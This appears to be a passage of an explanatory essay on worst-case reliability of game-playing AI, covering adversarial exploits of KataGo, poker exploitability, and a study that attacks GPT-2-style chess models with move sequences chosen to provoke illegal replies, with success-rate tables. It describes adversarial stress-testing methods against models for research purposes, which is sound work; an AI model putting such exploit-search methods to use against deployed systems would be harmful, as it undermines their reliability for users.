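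The title is wrong if "superhuman" means beating the best people in ordinary play, since even Shin Jin-seo needed two handicap stones to win his match against KataGo. But if a superhuman program has to beat every person, the title is right, at least about the programs that people have attacked successfully.

A professional who uses KataGo to review normal games mostly needs it to play better than people do in ordinary games. Its average performance in those games is a poor guide for someone relying on it against an opponent who has studied its weaknesses.

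Tseng and colleagues call the standard about avoidable mistakes human robustness. They describe it informally as being consistently superhuman, so that a program's worst performance is better than a person's average one. How demanding the standard is depends on whether that person is a layperson, an amateur, a professional or a world champion.

Anyone using the standard must also state which opponents it covers, because no program can meet it against every possible opponent. An absurd but possible opponent, for example, could be far stronger than any program yet resign as soon as it detects that a person has chosen a move. Handing one decision to a person would then always turn a loss into a win, so every program would fail the standard.

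### Chess engines and poker programs

Chess programs have had weaknesses too, as Kasparov's blocked position against Fritz in 2003 and Leela Chess Zero's missed checkmate show. But nobody appears to have published a method that lets an amateur regularly beat a current top chess engine in normal games.

Some differences between the games and programs could explain this. When AlphaZero played Stockfish, Stockfish examined almost 900 times as many positions per second, and such a broad search is less likely to miss a short trap. Strong players also generally believe that perfect play in chess leads to a draw, so a small mistake needn't lose the game. Go has no draws when the komi includes a half point, so a single mistake can change which side is winning.

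The absence of a known exploit is still weak evidence of safety. Go players used KataGo for about three years without anyone, as far as is known, exploiting its weakness with rings. At the start of 2022, people could have said that KataGo had no known exploit, as they can now say of chess engines. A dedicated attack that failed would be better evidence, though not proof.

Poker provides a different kind of evidence because researchers can calculate exploitability exactly for some versions of the game. Wang and colleagues mention CFR, the algorithm for approximating an equilibrium, as a promising alternative to self-play because it has beaten professional poker players. They also note that it is hard to apply to games with very many situations.

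In its basic form, CFR stores a separate strategy for every situation a player can distinguish, so it doesn't have to generalise from one to another. The competition programs that Lisý and Bowling attacked grouped similar hands and played every hand in a group the same way, which is a form of generalisation, and they lost heavily. Zhou and Riis saw a similar difference in five-heap Nim, where a table did better than a neural network.

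Poker shows that a program can come close to an equilibrium when it can cover the whole game. It is much weaker evidence that a program can do so by learning from part of a game and generalising to the rest, as a Go program must.

### Chess models trained on game records

The network that Ju and colleagues trained only on human games gave some evidence that the weakness with rings doesn't require self-play. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) tested a different kind of program that also learned without self-play.

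Twenty-four chess models were trained with the same design as GPT-2, an early language model. Each has 86 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. The models read a game as a list of moves, each written as the square a piece leaves and the square it goes to, and predict what comes next. They don't search, and their input doesn't include a picture of the board. To predict legal moves reliably, a model has to keep track of the pieces and work out the rules from the lists alone.

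Balogh and Jelasity call a model sound if it chooses a legal move after every legal sequence of moves that leaves a legal move available. This is a far lower standard than good play, and a person who knows the rules rarely fails it.

The models trained on the largest collections chose legal moves between 99.75% and 99.98% of the time in test games. But a model that makes a legal move 99.9% of the time still has about a 7% chance of making at least one illegal move in 75 turns.

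In the tests, the model played Black and an attacker played White, using only legal moves. The strongest attacker considered each of its legal moves, checked how much probability the model would then give to its most likely illegal reply, and chose the move that made this probability highest. It looked only one reply ahead and didn't try to win the game. For each model, Balogh and Jelasity ran 1,000 games starting with different short openings from the training data.

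The table gives the share of games in which the model made an illegal move, for models trained only to predict the next item in the list. White's moves came from the strongest attack, random choice, or the model itself, with illegal choices ruled out.

| Training games | Random White | Model plays White | Strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| **500,000 random games** | 95% | 42% | 99.6% |
| **10 million random games** | 67% | 17% | 97% |
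| **16 million human games** | 11% | 29% | about 39% |
| **The same 16 million, after 30 random moves by each side** | 50% | 35% | 86% |

None of the 24 models was sound. Training on 20 times as many random games made a large difference against a random opponent but very little against the strongest attack, though that attack generally took longer to succeed.

The model trained on human games looked much safer until games began with random openings, which raised the attack's success rate from about 39% to 86%. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that models trained on good games had seemed reliable because they tend to return to familiar kinds of game. Unfamiliar positions alone cause much of the increase, since after random openings even random White moves led to an illegal reply in half the games.

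Many of the models also suddenly became extremely unreliable when a test game ran longer than any they had trained on. Balogh and Jelasity had removed every game longer than 150 moves from the data, but the way the pieces move doesn't depend on how long a game has lasted. The failure was especially common in models trained on large collections to predict all the legal moves instead of just the next one played.

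A further experiment tested whether models that make illegal moves lack information about the board or fail to use it. The researchers trained a simple decoder to read the positions of the pieces from a model's internal activity, then used an attack designed to make the decoder as inaccurate as possible. For the model trained on human games, 81% of the illegal moves it made under this attack were also illegal on the decoded board. The figure was 98% for a version also trained to predict the board. (The paper's text and table heading describe these figures in opposite ways, but only this reading fits its conclusion.) So when the models made illegal moves, they often contained enough information about the board to rule those moves out.

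A program can thus have a usable representation of the board but make little use of it when choosing moves. Something similar may be true of KataGo, but this experiment can't establish that, because the two programs have different designs and tasks.

The study is good evidence that a program can have high average accuracy and still fail badly in unfamiliar positions without being trained by self-play. It provides little evidence about highly skilled players, because Balogh and Jelasity tested only one network design and measured whether moves were legal, not how well the models played. A normal chess engine can't make an illegal move, because programmers build the rules into it.

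Large language models share the basic design of these chess models, but they are much larger, learn from more varied text, and can work through a position in writing before answering. They might therefore make fewer illegal moves, or fail for other reasons. Tseng and colleagues note that image classifiers and large language models also fail badly on inputs designed to mislead them. Those attacks usually alter an image or a prompt, so they aren't direct evidence about play against an adaptive opponent. A language model's win rate against fixed opponents wouldn't be direct evidence either, just as KataGo's results against professionals didn't reveal its weakness.

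### Average skill and worst-case reliability

Wang and colleagues ask whether improving a system's average performance also makes it reliable in the worst case. They chose KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. It is far stronger than any human, and it trains by playing against an opponent that is trying to win.

Tseng and colleagues note that an attacker in Go can only choose a legal move each turn. They also argue that Go has no basic conflict between ordinary skill and safety against attacks, because a perfect player would be as good as possible at both. In image recognition, by contrast, making a program safer against attacks may make it less accurate on normal images.

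If Go is such a favourable case, the failure of its programs is a bad sign for systems in less favourable ones. But Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Large groups can depend on stones far across the board, and capturing one such group can decide the game. We can't tell from experiments on Go alone which of these features matters more.

KataGo shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still make elementary mistakes. The chess models support only the weaker claim that a system can have high average accuracy and still make such mistakes, because they weren't known to be strong players.

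Reliability can improve with skill. Without search, the KataGo network from a quarter of the way through training lost every game to the simple program that plays along the edge, while the latest network lost fewer than half of its games as Black against it. The chess model trained on 16 million human games was also harder to attack from familiar openings than any of the models trained on random games, although its data differed in quality as well as quantity. But reliability may improve much more slowly than skill, and results against ordinary opponents don't show how much it improves.

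Wang and colleagues found that reaching a given win rate took more computation against a repaired KataGo than against the original. They thought it plausible that, with much more training on such positions, exploiting KataGo would eventually take a prohibitive amount of computation. The successful attack on the May 2024 network shows that this hadn't happened by then.
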